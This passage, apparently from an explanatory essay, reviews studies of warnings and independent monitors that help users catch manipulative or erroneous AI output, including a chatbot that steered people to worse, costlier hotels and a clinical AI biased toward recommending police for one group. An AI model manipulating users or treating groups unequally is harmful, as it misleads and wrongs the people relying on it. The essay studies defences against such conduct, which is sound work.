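| | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative messages flagged |
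|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning made a statistically significant difference to people's choices. Half of those without help chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse-rated than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who received this warning. Requiring a written reply had no detectable extra benefit, but with 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that it did harm.

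The warnings did not lead people to flag more messages themselves. They may have seen no reason to, because the dog had already barked.

It is unclear whether the warnings made people more discerning or just more suspicious. Some choices in the conversations involved no manipulation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report whether the warnings led people to turn down sound suggestions as well. People who received the dismissable warning saw it about 13 times on average, and about four of those warnings appeared on messages that weren't meant to be manipulative. The researchers also didn't measure how much attention the warnings took.

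Research on misinformation suggests that warnings needn't cause general distrust. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis by Simchon and colleagues (2026) of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which teaching people about manipulative techniques in advance helped them tell reliable material from unreliable without making them distrust everything. But in five studies by Pennycook and colleagues (2024), with 7,286 people, training about emotional manipulation helped people recognise it, but helped them tell true claims from false ones only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

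Warnings failed in Naaman's writing experiments, which is a good reason to doubt that these results carry over to self-like interfaces. However, those warnings came before or after the writing. A warning beside each slanted suggestion might work better, because the writer would know exactly what to question.

### When people stop noticing the warning

Users can stop noticing a cue that is always present, just as a carpenter stops noticing the hammer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite Vance and colleagues (2018), who used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to study how people tune out security warnings they see repeatedly. Changing a warning's appearance can slow this down. *Who Does What?* mentions a similar problem, "alert fatigue" among doctors.

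Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed their on-screen dog so that users would notice its bark. The dog is always visible, sleeping when the chat is inactive and sitting up when the chat is active, so a bark is a change in something familiar. But each session took only 30 to 40 minutes, which is too short to show whether users would still notice the bark after six months.

A cue that appears only when the risk is high should stay effective longer than one that is always present, and it can save the user attention. Suppose an AI assistant makes 200 statements a day, four of them wrong, and marks only the 20 riskiest, which include three of the errors. A user who examines 60% of the marked statements looks at 12 a day and examines 1.8 errors on average. If every statement were marked, she would have to examine 90 a day to reach the same number of errors.

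The advantage depends on how well the system identifies risky statements. If it chose 20 at random, they would include 0.4 errors on average, and a user who examined 12 of them would find one error about every four days. Risk-triggered cues can therefore make good use of limited attention only if something other than the user can already estimate where the errors are.

Jenkins and colleagues (2016) found that people were much less likely to disregard a security message that arrived at a quieter moment than one that interrupted another task. An AI that acts while the user is talking or moving may have no quiet moment to show a warning before the harm is done. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) found that temporarily blocking a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. For rare and serious decisions, such as sending money or taking medicine, briefly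 blocking the action may be worth the annoyance.

### When the user doesn't know enough

None of these measures gives people knowledge they lack. Asking Faiza to answer first wouldn't tell her what deep-sea creatures eat, and asking her what the AI assumed might only lead her to invent a plausible assumption. In Kokje's experiment, answering first couldn't expose mistakes that the person and the AI both made. Payment and feedback improved sensitivity in Shaw and Nave's study, but the tasks were logic puzzles, which people can solve by thinking harder.

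A second source can supply knowledge the user lacks. Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling the Facts*, tested a smartwatch that vibrated and showed a brief correction when the wearer heard a false claim. The 34 participants each watched two sets of short videos on subjects such as health, animals and technology, one set with the watch and one without. The researchers set the warnings in advance, using videos from an existing fact-checked collection, so the watch didn't have to check claims itself. They made it wrong about one claim in eight.

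People rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 7. Their average belief in false claims fell from 3.6 to 2.4 with the watch, whereas it ended at 3.9 without it. Belief in true claims did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the watch helped people tell true claims from false ones without making them more suspicious in general. People also didn't take significantly longer with the watch.

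But people followed the watch when it was wrong. Their belief in true claims usually rose by about 1.5 points after the video, but when the watch wrongly labelled a true claim false, belief fell by about 1 point. When the watch missed a false claim, people did not become more doubtful. They had become more accurate mainly by following a device that was usually right.

This is the closest of these trials to a self-like interface, because people wore the device and felt its warnings on their skin. But the claims came from strangers in videos, and the watch was a separate alarm. An AI that felt like part of its user would be the source of the claims, as the videos were, and nobody knows whether people would accept a watch's correction of what seemed to be their own thought.

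A second source also has to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. An independent checker disputes 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones:

| | Wrong answers disputed | Right answers disputed | Disputes that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checker | 16 | 49 | about 1 in 4 |
| Checker that shares half of the AI's errors | 8 | 49 | about 1 in 7 |

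Poonsiriwong and colleagues want monitors to be separate from the chatbots they watch and independent of the companies that provide those chatbots. Asking the same chatbot "Are you sure?" is a weaker check, because whatever caused the first mistake may cause it again. When two sources disagree, the user may not know which is right, but she has a reason to consult a third before acting.

Some errors can't be recognised in any single case, even by an expert. The clinicians who followed the biased AI had medical knowledge, but sending the police to one emergency can look defensible. The bias lies in how often the system recommends police for one group compared with another.

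A later review of a system's records can reveal unequal treatment of groups that a single user would probably miss. Suppose a system recommends calling the police in 30% of emergencies involving one group of men and 20% of comparable emergencies involving another. Someone who sees ten cases from each group would see, on average, three recommendations in one and two in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. With 500 cases from each group, the averages are 150 and 100, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times.

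The review comes too late to help the people in those 1,000 emergencies, but it can still lead someone to repair or withdraw the system, whether or not the clinicians noticed the AI at the time. It requires records of both the AI's recommendations and the final decisions. Without both, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the bias came from the system or its users.
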